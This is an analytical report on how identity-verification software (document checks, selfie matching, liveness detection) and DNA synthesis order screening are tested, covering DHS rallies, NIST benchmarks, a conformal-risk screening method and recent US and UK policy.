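People increasingly prove who they are on their phones when they open a bank account, apply for a government benefit or recover a lost account. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry specification from the FIDO Alliance, describes how the user shows an identity document to the camera and then takes a selfie or a live video, and how software scores both. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run large public tests of such software at the Maryland Test Facility. DHS tested each automated check separately and left out the staff who deal with rejected users, whereas the FAA had measured a machine and its operators together in San Francisco.

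### Three checks and their error rates

Document validation uses photographs to check whether the identity document is genuine. Selfie matching compares the user's face with the portrait on the document. Liveness detection, which specialists call presentation attack detection, looks for signs that the camera is pointed at a mask, a printout or a screen instead of a live person. Active systems make the user do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive ones analyse an image or video that the phone has already taken.

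Each check can wrongly refuse an honest user (a false rejection) or wrongly let a fraud through (a false acceptance). A rejection is this field's version of a flag, so the false rejection rate is the false alarm rate under another name, and the false acceptance rate is one minus sensitivity. Testers have separate terms for each check:

| Check | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Document validation | Document false rejection rate | Document false acceptance rate |
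| Selfie matching | False non-match rate | False match rate |
| Liveness detection | Bona fide presentation classification error rate | Attack presentation classification error rate |

A matcher can also fail before making a comparison because it can't find a usable face in one of the pictures. Testers report how often this happens as the failure-to-extract rate. Sometimes software returns no answer, and testers must decide how to count that. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested liveness software under a "failure is suspicious" policy, which counts a non-response as a rejection. This is sensible for security, since otherwise a fraudster could get in by crashing the software, but it means that some false rejections are technical faults rather than misclassifications.

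### The first demonstration

DHS announced its first series of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, in December 2022, according to Nextgov's *DHS to issue identity tech "challenge" for industry* (2022). The demonstration had one track for each check. TSA, NIST and the forensic laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, a DHS agency, helped run it.

DHS tested 12 document-checking systems on 1,000 genuine US state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. It withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters, but Arun Vemury, who leads the work at DHS, said the error rates were "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. NIST adopted that recommendation in its guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding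 the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

Matching went better. DHS recruited 1,633 volunteers and tested 16 systems. About 55% of the errors arose while the software was extracting the portrait from the document, before comparing any faces. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* adds that 14 of the 16 systems had a face extraction failure rate below 1% on selfies, but only six did on documents. Rotated portraits were a common cause of the document failures. Once a system had both faces, the median false non-match rate was about 0.2%.

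The thresholds were less reliable. Each was supposed to make its matcher accept one random impostor in 10,000. Of 14 matchers that DHS checked on a second set of photographs, four accepted at least three times as many impostors as intended, and five accepted a third as many or fewer. Impostors who were of the same sex and race as the victim and of a similar age succeeded about ten times as often as random ones. A bank that sets its threshold from a vendor's figures may therefore get a false match rate very different from the one it chose.

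In the liveness track, DHS tested six active and 15 passive systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two systems of each type stopped every attack. But the median active system accepted only 85% of honest users, and active systems wrongly rejected people aged 46 and over 20% of the time, compared with 9% for younger adults.

### The 2025 rally

DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally. This time it set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure, based on what the demonstration had shown to be achievable. It published the results in 2026, using aliases for the vendors. Most of the vendors known by name chose to announce their own good results.

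Matching was again the strongest component. Of 16 systems, 10 met every minimum and five met all the main goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But three systems rejected more than half of genuine pairs, perhaps because their vendors had configured them badly. For the median system, similar-looking impostors raised the false match rate elevenfold. DHS judged the rate for such impostors acceptable in only seven systems, so at least three of the ten that met every minimum fell short on this harder measure.

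The company Paravision had the lowest false match rate, with 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. That is an excellent result, but the comparisons didn't involve eight million separate impostors. The rally had 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, and comparing every volunteer's selfie from each phone with every other volunteer's document gives 7,985,376 pairs. If DHS made up the pairs this way, each face appeared in thousands of them. The result is strong evidence of how the system performs on these volunteers, but somewhat weaker evidence of how it would perform on other people.

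Samples of genuine pairs are much smaller. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* explains that DHS scored a system on its worst combination of phone and issuing state, where a single error could be one in 298 cases. By the rule of three, even with no errors in 298 cases, the false rejection rate could still be about 1%.

Document validation was much weaker. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) reports that DHS used three phones to photograph 2,032 genuine identity documents and fakes that investigators had seized. The pictures were clean, so the results are close to a best case. The documents came from only two states, Maryland and California.

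Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of the seven systems, one met the goal for security, a different one met the goal for usability, and only one met every minimum. One system rejected over 97% of genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to get through as a real licence.

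The two best systems made opposite trade-offs. Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, while Incode's accepted 13.79% of fakes and rejected 0.6% of genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. If 1,000 of 100,000 applicants used a fake, Incode's system would accept about 138 of them and Microblink's about 9. But Microblink's would also turn away about 2,500 more honest applicants, or about 20 for each extra fake it stopped. A benefits office and a bank could reasonably choose differently. DHS measured each product at a single setting, so neither could tell from these results how the error rates would change if the vendor moved the threshold.

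Liveness detection fell between the two, as the results in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* show. This table counts the systems that met at least the minimum for each kind of error:

| Type of system | Tested | Met minimum for false rejection | Met minimum for false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 2 | 3 |
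| Passive liveness | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Most passive systems rarely rejected honest users but accepted too many attacks. The exception was Paravision's, which wrongly rejected under 0.5% of honest users and accepted 1.7% of attacks. Among the active systems, Identy's stopped every attack but rejected 6% of honest users, slightly over the 5% limit. Idemia Public Security's met all the minimum requirements, with 4.8% false rejections and 3.3% false acceptances, though it took users an average of 23 seconds.

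Vendors' announcements need careful reading because they may not cover every attack class in a test. Aware, for example, announced that no attack in classes A and B had fooled its active system, but Identy's chief executive described the test as having three classes.

### What honest users face

An honest user must pass all three checks. Suppose that they wrongly reject 5%, 3% and 2% of honest users. If the errors are independent, the share who pass everything is

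0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.903,

so about 9.7% fail at least one check. Independence matters little to this sum. If the same people fail every check, the total is 5%, and if nobody fails more than one, it is 10%.

At a webinar on September 30, 2026, DHS gave a comparable figure for real products, saying that about one in four legitimate users fail the full process (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*). The median success rates were 99% for matching, 96% for liveness and 79% for documents. These rates multiply to 75%, so DHS probably calculated the figure instead of sending volunteers through all three checks. If each component works as well in the chain as it did alone, the overall failure rate would be between 21% and 26%, depending on how much the errors overlap. Most of the failures come from the document check, which would reject 21% of honest users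 even if matching and liveness detection were perfect.

These medians describe a typical product of each kind, but a buyer can choose better ones. In theory, Microblink's document check combined with Paravision's matching and liveness software would reject only about 3.7% of honest users, though none of the rally's three tracks tested that combination.

Earlier results suggest that good combinations are rare. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of document, matching and liveness software. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC is a contractor on the DHS tests and also sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need them.

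The demonstration had 12 document systems, 12 matchers that could compare a selfie with a document, and 21 liveness systems, which give 12 × 12 × 21 = 3,024 combinations. DHS therefore most likely combined the results of the separate tracks on paper, without connecting the products. Since matching and liveness detection usually accepted most honest users, the document results that DHS withheld probably explain much of the 46% figure. The rise from 46% to about 75% in the later figures isn't necessarily progress, because the products and documents had changed, and the median of many combinations is a different statistic from a product of three medians.

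### Why strong matching can't rescue weak document checks

Multiplying the false acceptance rates as well would give the odds only for a fraudster who has to beat all three checks, and few do. If a document check accepts 13.79% of fakes, a liveness check accepts 3.3% of attacks and a matcher accepts 0.01% of impostors, the product is about one in two million. That rate applies to someone who presents a fake document, wears a mask and still does not look like the person on the document.

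A fraudster can put their own photograph on a fake licence with another person's name. The face matcher and the liveness check would both correctly pass them, because the selfie matches the portrait and the person is alive. Only the document check can stop this fraud. At Incode's rate, about 14% of such attempts would get past it, and a better face matcher would not change that.

If a thief uses a stolen genuine licence, the document check should pass. If the thief relies on resembling the owner, the matcher has to tell them apart, so the relevant result is the elevenfold rise for similar-looking impostors. If the thief instead holds up a good picture of the owner, the matcher should report a match, so catching the thief depends on liveness detection.

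An attacker who can choose between these methods will pick the one that works best, so the relevant false acceptance rate is close to the highest of the three, not their product. A fraudster who could submit five different fakes, each with an independent 13.79% chance of success, would get at least one through about 52% of the time. The rally's error rates don't account for any limit a bank might place on attempts.

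In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds manipulated or AI-generated video into the data stream. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that European standards bodies have a separate specification for testing defences against injection because it differs from holding a mask or screen up to a lens. DHS's next rally will include passports, AI-generated documents and a new track for deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. When DHS announced the rally in September 2026, it had not published the deepfake protocol, so outsiders could not tell whether the track would cover injection.

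### Errors that pass from one step to the next

In the DHS presentation *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities*, Vemury (2022) warned that subsystems may not work together as expected and that their interactions can introduce errors affecting the whole system.

The document photograph is an obvious place for this to happen, because two checks depend on it. Glare or a crooked angle can make a genuine licence look suspicious and also spoil the portrait that the matcher needs. The matching tracks caught part of the problem, since each matcher had to find and crop the portrait itself, and in 2025 some still failed at that step. But in a commercial product, one vendor's software may crop the portrait and another's may match it. Separate tracks cannot detect when the matching software fails on a crop that the cropping software accepts.

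Howard and colleagues measured how much the capture step affects liveness detection. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took selfies with three phones, and the researchers ran the images through nine commercial passive systems. Some volunteers took pictures in office lighting or near darkness while a staff member guided them and checked the result. All of them also used an app that took the picture automatically, without staff help, as a real service would. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of honest users, and the researchers used 3% as the benchmark.

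With staff guidance and office lighting, seven of the nine systems met the benchmark on all three phones. Four did with automatic capture, and only one did in low light. One system made no errors in office light or with automatic capture, but in low light it rejected 66% of honest users on an iPhone and only 4% on a Samsung. Another made no errors with staff guidance but had a 21% error rate with automatic capture on its worst phone. A buyer who saw only the office results could not have told these two systems from the one that worked in every condition.

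The automatic pictures also had warmer, more frontal lighting than the guided ones, so the app may not be the only cause of the difference. Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical system's false rejections rise from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The study did not include attacks, so it does not show whether poor images also help fraudsters.

A test of finished products captures failures that arise between components. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), volunteers used their own phones to photograph their faces and identity cards for five commercial products. The median product accepted only 85% of genuine users, according to SAIC. Three of the five products used matching algorithms that NIST had tested, so at least one of the three that accepted 85% or fewer had a NIST-tested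 algorithm. The study measured how often products rejected genuine users, so it complements the DHS tests of fraud but can't replace them.

### The people who handle rejections

Vemury's presentation lists human adjudication as a component of a face recognition system, along with the camera and the matcher. The demonstration and the rally did not test human adjudication. But what happens to a rejected user often depends on a staff member, who may look at the images again or interview the user by video.

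The workload for staff can be large. Suppose 1% of 100,000 applicants are fraudsters, and the software rejects 25% of honest applicants and 90% of fraudsters. Staff would receive 24,750 honest applicants and 900 fraudsters, so only about 3.5% of their cases would be fraud. At ten minutes each, the cases would take 4,275 hours. If the service hires too few reviewers, honest applicants wait. EPIC's *APA Comments*, a US privacy group's submission to NIST, describes queues for human referees after automated checks by the company ID.me had failed, and argues that some people could not get government benefits when they most needed them.

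Like the operators in San Francisco, these staff never see the dangers the machine missed, in this case 100 fraudsters, and they may become too willing to approve appeals. A fraudster the software caught could then get in on appeal. To measure this, testers would need to send real staff both known fraudsters and honest users who had failed the automated checks, and record the decisions. They would also need to record how long each honest user waited, since a correct override that comes a month late may be of little use to someone who needs the money now.

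### Capture and matching in one working system

DHS has tested connected components before. Its Biometric Technology Rallies, which began in 2018, test face and iris recognition at a mock security checkpoint. In the first rally, 364 volunteers took part in 4,368 assessments, and each system had to capture and match images within a realistic time, according to Biometric Update's *DHS 'very pleased' with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D*.

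The rallies separate failures to capture an image from failures to match it. Suppose 1,000 people walk through, the camera gets no usable picture of 80, and the matcher fails to recognise 10 of the remaining 920. The matcher's success rate is 98.9%, but the whole system recognises only 91% of people. A perfect matcher would raise that figure by one percentage point, while a perfect camera could raise it by nearly eight. A test on stored photographs would miss the larger problem because it would exclude the people whom the camera failed to capture.

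The design also makes faults easier to trace. In the Maryland Test Facility's *mdtf public* code collection, capture systems submit images through one interface and document matchers receive them through another. Testers who keep the images that pass between components can tell whether the camera or the matcher caused an error, and can run another matcher on the same images.

In a similar rally for phones, each volunteer would photograph a document and take a selfie once, and the same images would go through all three checks and then to the staff. Testers would count how many honest users got through and at which step the others failed, and do the same for each kind of fraud. With several vendors for each component, DHS could also compare combinations that it has apparently evaluated only on paper so far.

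## DNA orders: building a fair test for sequence screening

Researchers can order DNA by sending a company the sequence as a text file, and they receive the molecule by post. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few contain part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. The company is the last organisation that can stop such an order before the molecule is made. Vaccine developers need some of the same sequences, so companies check the customer as well as the sequence.

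Sequence screening looks easier to test than luggage or face screening, because a tester can send the same text file to every company. The main difficulty has been agreeing on the right answer for each sequence.

### From sequence to flag to expert

Software compares a DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, meaning DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the company investigates the customer, institution and intended use before deciding whether to fill the order, according to Gammack in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack works in the industry and wants binding rules, partly because companies that skip the checks can take business from those that do them.

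An expert also has to decide whether the flag is right. In *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues (2024) explain that software can rarely determine whether the law controls a sequence, because the regulations are so complex. It usually just clears or flags each sequence and leaves the rest to a person. Investigating one sequence by hand can take several hours and requires knowledge of microbiology, biochemistry and toxicology. Wrongly clearing a sequence can bring severe fines for shipping DNA without an export licence, and wrongly upholding a flag delays harmless research.

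As in the San Francisco airport trial, the experts see only what the machine flags, so they can't correct its misses.

Companies and the US government have disagreed about how much to rely on human experts. Under the government's 2010 guidance, software flagged an order according to its single closest match in a database. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, instead had a person assess the full list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The government acknowledged criticism of its method but thought it would be hard to write clear, consistent criteria for when a person should look. An automatic rule is easier to test because it gives the same answer every time, but a person can use evidence that the rule ignores.

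### Why companies wanted a shared test

In November 2022, DNA companies, software developers, regulators and pathogen experts held an online workshop on testing sequence screening tools. Beal, Carter and colleagues (2022) write in *Workshop Report* that many organisations had private test sets but few shared them. The consortium gave new members a small set of controlled sequences and a set of 1,000 mostly uncontrolled ones, but both were badly out of date.

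The participants wanted tests of different sizes for different purposes. A few sequences are enough to check that a company has correctly integrated a tool into its ordering system. Certifying a tool takes a much larger sample, including harmless sequences that closely resemble dangerous ones. Developers need the widest set, including the mislabelled and borderline cases that cause disagreement.

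Workshop participants also worried about how a shared test would affect the industry. Developers might tune their tools to the test and make them worse at screening real orders, which is a reason to draw a fresh sample from a larger pool each time. A minimum standard might become the most anyone tries to achieve. The test might also label a sequence as controlled when a company had shipped it years earlier after a reasonable assessment, which could create legal liability. The workshop left open who should have authority to change a label.

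### Four tools and three groups of organisms

A working group of the consortium built a prototype between March and September 2023. Four tool developers (Aclid, Battelle, NTI and Raytheon BBN) and two DNA companies took part. The group chose three of the 39 groups of organisms in the consortium's database of regulated pathogens: a group of viruses, a bacterium and a fungus. It took sequences of 200 to 10,000 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) from a public database. Each developer then ran its own tool on the sequences with its usual settings.

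The tools produced different kinds of output, so Wheeler and colleagues converted the results to a common set of labels. They labeled a sequence "flag" if at least one tool flagged it and none cleared it, and "no flag" if at least two tools cleared it and none flagged it. They used "optional flag" if no tool flagged or cleared the sequence but it occurred only in a regulated pathogen. If one tool flagged a sequence and another cleared it, the group discussed the gene and the published evidence, and labeled the sequence "undetermined" if they still couldn't settle it.

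| Group | Sequences on which the tools agreed | Share of those labelled optional | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 100% | None | None |
| Bacterium | 88.9% | More than a third | 11.1% |
| Fungus | 98.4% | Nearly five-sixths | 1.7% |

For the viruses, the tools flagged 99.87% of the sequences, and the rest turned out to be errors in the public database. For the fungus, the 98.4% agreement was mostly agreement that the answer was unknown. Only about one fungal sequence in six received a definite "flag" or "no flag", so a test scored on definite answers would have to leave out most of the fungal sequences.

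Another weakness of the method as a reference standard is that the labels came largely from the tools that a later test would score. The group discussed only the sequences on which tools conflicted, so errors the tools shared could go unnoticed. If two tools wrongly cleared a dangerous sequence and the others didn't flag it, the prototype would record it as harmless, and any tool that later caught it would appear to have raised a false alarm.

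### Why the right answer was in dispute

Part of the problem was that an expert can know exactly which organism a sequence came from and still not know whether the sequence is dangerous. Beal and colleagues note that scientists often know what every gene in a small virus does, and nearly all of a listed virus counts as controlled. But most of the DNA in a listed bacterium or fungus has nothing to do with causing disease. Many genes also help a microbe live in close contact with a host, and harmless species have them too.

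Much of the remaining disagreement arose because export control lists contain few practical details on how to decide whether a particular sequence is dangerous or regulated. Wheeler and colleagues sorted the 125 undetermined bacterial sequences into 18 clusters. Thirteen clusters contained genes for routine functions, which the group judged to be of minimal risk but whose legal status was unclear. Only two contained disease-linked genes whose importance scientists disputed, and the other three contained poorly labelled material. More laboratory research would not settle the legal status of the thirteen, because a regulator has to decide whether export controls cover them.

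Developers filled these gaps differently. Some tools flagged a sequence unless there was evidence it was harmless, while others passed it unless there was evidence it was dangerous. A large company that makes many cheap, short pieces of DNA has reason to prefer fewer flags, while a small one with a few expensive orders can investigate more of them. Scoring both against one answer key partly measures how much risk each is willing to accept.

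The official definition was also changing. The US health department, HHS (2023), recommended that screening expand over time from regulated organisms and toxins to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) defines a sequence of concern as one known to contribute to disease or toxicity, and also as one that best matches a regulated agent and does not occur in an unregulated one. A routine gene found only in a listed bacterium meets the second description but not the first.

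### NIST's benchmark

NIST built a benchmark of sequences 200 base pairs long, which six tool developers tried and found fit for purpose. In August 2025, NIST turned this approach into a monthly test, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Companies receive 1,000 sequences through one of three partner organisations, label each "flag" or "no flag", and return the labels for scoring. Of the 1,000, 200 are true positives, 200 are true negatives and 600 don't count towards the score.

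To pass, a company needs a sensitivity above 0.95 and an accuracy above 0.75. In figures for July 2026, the median sensitivity was 0.9675 and the median accuracy was 0.9788. NIST doesn't publish the range, so the weakest results could be much lower.

The pass marks are much stricter about misses than about false alarms. To pass, a company must flag at least 191 of the 200 dangerous sequences. But if it flags all 200, it can also flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass, with 301 correct answers out of 400. In practice, a false alarm rate near 50% would overwhelm the company's experts.

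The July medians suggest that typical companies do far better than that. If both medians belonged to the same company, it would have flagged only about 1% of the harmless sequences. Even so, if 10 of every 100,000 sequences it received were dangerous, it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones along with them. Reviewing those false alarms at three hours each would take about 3,000 hours of expert time. Real orders may be easier to clear than NIST's harmless examples, which would mean fewer false alarms.

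False alarms take up experts' time and can also cause decision fatigue. Wheeler and colleagues and the workshop report both warn of this fatigue, in which reviewers grow used to dismissing flags and eventually clear a real danger. The accuracy mark of 0.75 gives companies little reason to guard against it.

A single month's result is also noisy. If a company's true sensitivity equals the July median and the test sequences are independent, the company would still fail about one month in eight by chance. Repeating the test every month helps, and changing the sequences makes it harder to tune a tool to the answers.

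NIST keeps removing sequences from the positive set that turn out not to be functionally dangerous. This is fair to the companies, since none should fail because of a wrong label. But a test without disputed cases measures performance only on sequences where the answer is clear, and experts spend much of their time on the disputed ones.

### Twelve real orders

The monthly test covers only labelling. Companies know they are being tested, and nobody has to question a customer or refuse a sale. NIST came closer to testing the whole system when it ordered DNA that it needed for its own reference materials. In June 2025, it ordered pieces containing fragments of viral DNA from one company, which flagged the order and made NIST complete follow-up checks. NIST then sent the same request to other companies.

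Of twelve orders, nine led to some follow-up and three went through without any. NIST gives three explanations for the lack of follow-up: the company did not screen for sequences of concern, it screened and judged the DNA to be safe, or it found a sequence of concern but recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The first is a screening failure, but the other two may be sound decisions. Recording whether the DNA arrived would not distinguish these cases, so a tester also needs to know why each company acted as it did.

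Twelve orders are too few to estimate a rate for the industry. Because NIST was a legitimate customer, the exercise tested whether companies noticed the sequences and asked questions, but not whether they would refuse a customer who gave bad answers.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Most tools check whether a DNA sequence resembles a known danger. In October 2025, researchers reported that some tools had missed AI-redesigned proteins in computer tests, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A benchmark of known sequences can't measure performance on unfamiliar ones, so researchers have looked for tests that include new sequences.

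*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) combines such a test with a statistical limit on misses. It uses data on 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database.

The method begins by giving each protein three scores. The first measures how closely its sequence resembles that of any known toxin. The second comes from five language models, which rate the protein's hazard from 0 to 1 based on its database entry, including its name, source organism and function. The method drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the other three. For the third score, the method converts the text of the entry into a list of numbers and measures how close it lies to clusters of entries for known toxins. A formula then combines the three scores into one. Its weights can't be negative, so stronger evidence of danger never lowers the total.

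Hasan then held out one family of organisms at a time. The ten families included snakes, spiders, scorpions, cone snails and sea anemones. For each family, Hasan removed all of its toxins, then used 70% of the remaining data to fit the formula and the other 30% to set the threshold. The test used the held-out family's toxins and twice as many harmless proteins. Shuffling all the toxins together would have made the test too easy, because the formula would have been fitted on near-copies of the test toxins.

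The last step sets the threshold by conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average error rate below a chosen limit. Suppose n known toxins are available for calibration and the acceptable miss rate is α. The method picks the highest threshold for which

(n × observed miss rate + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 added to the numerator counts the next, unseen toxin as a miss. If that toxin comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. So if misses make up at most a share α of the n + 1 even under this pessimistic assumption, the chance of missing the next toxin is at most α.

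The rule also sets a minimum amount of data. With no misses, the left side is 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is at most 0.05 only if n is at least 19. With fewer than 19 calibration toxins, the method can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% only by flagging everything. Allowing one miss requires at least 39 toxins. Hasan had between 51 and 58 for each family, so the threshold could miss one of them. A limit of one miss in 1,000 would require at least 999 toxins.

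The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure. With 19 calibration toxins and no misses, about one repetition in 20 would set a threshold with a true miss rate above 14.6%, which is also the zero-failure bound for 19 trials.

### What the test found

With α set to 0.05, the full method missed none of the 138 held-out toxins and wrongly flagged one harmless protein in 276 tests. Hasan also tried the scores separately and in combination. The table gives averages across the ten families.

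| Scores used | Miss rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence resemblance alone | 0% | 100% |
| Language models alone | 0% | 1.75% |
| Text comparison alone | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Language models and text comparison | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

Sequence resemblance missed no toxins only because its threshold was so low that it flagged every protein. Hasan attributes this to the unfamiliar families. But the threshold depends on the calibration toxins, which came from the other families, and the reference library held only about 130 toxins. A few calibration toxins with no close relative in such a small library would be enough to lower the threshold. Hasan also used a deliberately simple measure of resemblance and could not compare it with commercial tools, whose developers don't publish their methods. The 100% flag rate is therefore weak evidence about the screening that companies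 do.

The zero misses are encouraging but rest on small numbers. The true miss rate could still be almost 10% for the largest family, which had 29 test toxins, and 45% for the smallest, which had five. Some of the families also weren't very new to the method. When Hasan held out pit vipers, for instance, true vipers stayed in the data.

A bigger concern is that the language models read database entries already written by experts, which often describe what the protein does to its victims. The entries include keywords, and Hasan used the keyword "toxin" to decide which proteins counted as dangerous, so a fair test has to hide it from the models. The precautions against leaks described in Hasan's method section cover the reference libraries but not this keyword. Even with the keyword hidden, the models would be judging a description, whereas a DNA company receives a sequence and some information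 about the customer. A newly designed protein has no expert description.

### When new orders differ from the calibration data

The guarantee holds only if new toxins come from the same mix as the calibration toxins. Holding out a family deliberately breaks this condition, so Hasan adds a penalty to the 5%, based on how much the test proteins' scores differ from the calibration proteins' scores. The penalty is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, which raised the ceiling on the expected miss rate for a held-out family from 5% to between 24% and 49%.

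Even this ceiling is approximate, because Hasan estimated the penalty by comparing histograms of scores and acknowledges that the true value could be larger. The estimate also requires examples of the new danger, which a company doesn't have when something unfamiliar arrives.

Hasan concludes that certified screening now depends on more calibration data, not better algorithms, and calculates that the full database of about 6,000 toxins is large enough for the limit of one miss in 1,000. This holds for new toxins that resemble the old ones. But for the held-out families, the penalty for being different was much larger than any effect of the small sample, and adding more toxins from familiar families would not necessarily reduce it. The guarantee also covers only the flagging step, so an order still goes through if an expert dismisses a correct flag.

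### What the United States and Britain expect

US rules changed a month ago. Under a 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy from companies that screened orders, but those companies could choose their own tools and had to apply NIST standards only where these existed, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A May 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised or replaced. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, recommended that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that had passed an independent test of sequence screening by January 2026.

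The government missed that date. The old framework's definition of a dangerous sequence was due to broaden on October 13, 2026, shifting from what a sequence resembles to what it does. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before the change.

The White House issued a replacement on November 5. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will run simulated attacks on both the tools and the suppliers, so the policy includes component tests and something close to whole-system tests. The benchmark also has to change, and NIST is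 preparing a version with 50-base-pair sequences.

NIST will also maintain the official list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. This gives the tests a single answer key and settles the workshop's question about authority. The scientific uncertainty remains, and if the list is wrong about a sequence, tools that repeat the mistake will score better than tools that classify the sequence correctly.

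The government will be more directly involved in reviewing flagged orders. Verified screening tools will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. NIST still has to standardise the timing and procedures for these reports, which will affect how many false alarms reach investigators before an expert has looked at them. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified tool hasn't authorised, so the person at the machine can't simply override the refusal.

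The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on coverage in *Science*. But he also said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without certain funding. Bills in both chambers of Congress could extend screening to the whole market. The Senate bill would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

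The British guidance of October 2024 sets expectations for companies but doesn't make them a condition of funding, and it is more specific about reviewing orders than about testing screening systems. Under the guidance, companies should screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more, tell customers when an order contains a sequence of concern, check that the order is legitimate and keep records. They should report a suspicious order to the police if follow-up doesn't resolve their concerns. DSIT welcomes new testing standards and encourages measurement institutes to develop protocols and reference materials, but it sets no pass mark.

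Outsiders may never see detailed results from either country's companies. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic simulated attacks by 2030. They also want disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily find a weak supplier. NIST's anonymous results and published medians fit that aim, but laboratories can't use them to compare suppliers.

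## DNA customers: language models gather the evidence, a person decides

When sequence screening flags a DNA order, the company still has to decide whether to trust the customer. Most of that work is looking up information, and in 2026 researchers tested whether language models could do it.

### What a company has to find out

Companies check customers at up to three points, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. They verify identity and basic legitimacy when somebody opens an account, and shipping and payment details when an order arrives. The third check happens when they follow up on a flagged order.

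*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four policies issued in 2024: a US framework, the British guidance, an industry protocol and an ISO standard. All four expect companies to verify every customer's identity and, for a sequence of concern, also the customer's institution and legitimate use for that sequence. They agree less on what counts as proof. For example, only the British guidance and the industry protocol explicitly mention government-issued ID.

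Each of these checks is harder than it sounds. Most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and a match on a list may be a different person with the same name. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, researchers at well-established universities often use personal email addresses. Some highly reputable laboratories have no formal process for approving a project. Customers asked what the DNA is for often write only "research purposes", and a fuller answer may mean little to a reviewer who doesn't know the organism.

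*AI to screen DNA orders*, a grant proposal by Acelas, cites a 2015 estimate that companies spend 87% of their screening time following up flagged orders with customers. Most of that effort goes to harmless orders. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many people who submitted comments to the US health department named expert review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a policy essay, calls customer checks the real cost barrier to screening. It describes how its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a coworking space without being asked any questions. Until November 2026, US rules relied mainly on companies' own statements that they screened, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

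### Five tasks, five models and two people

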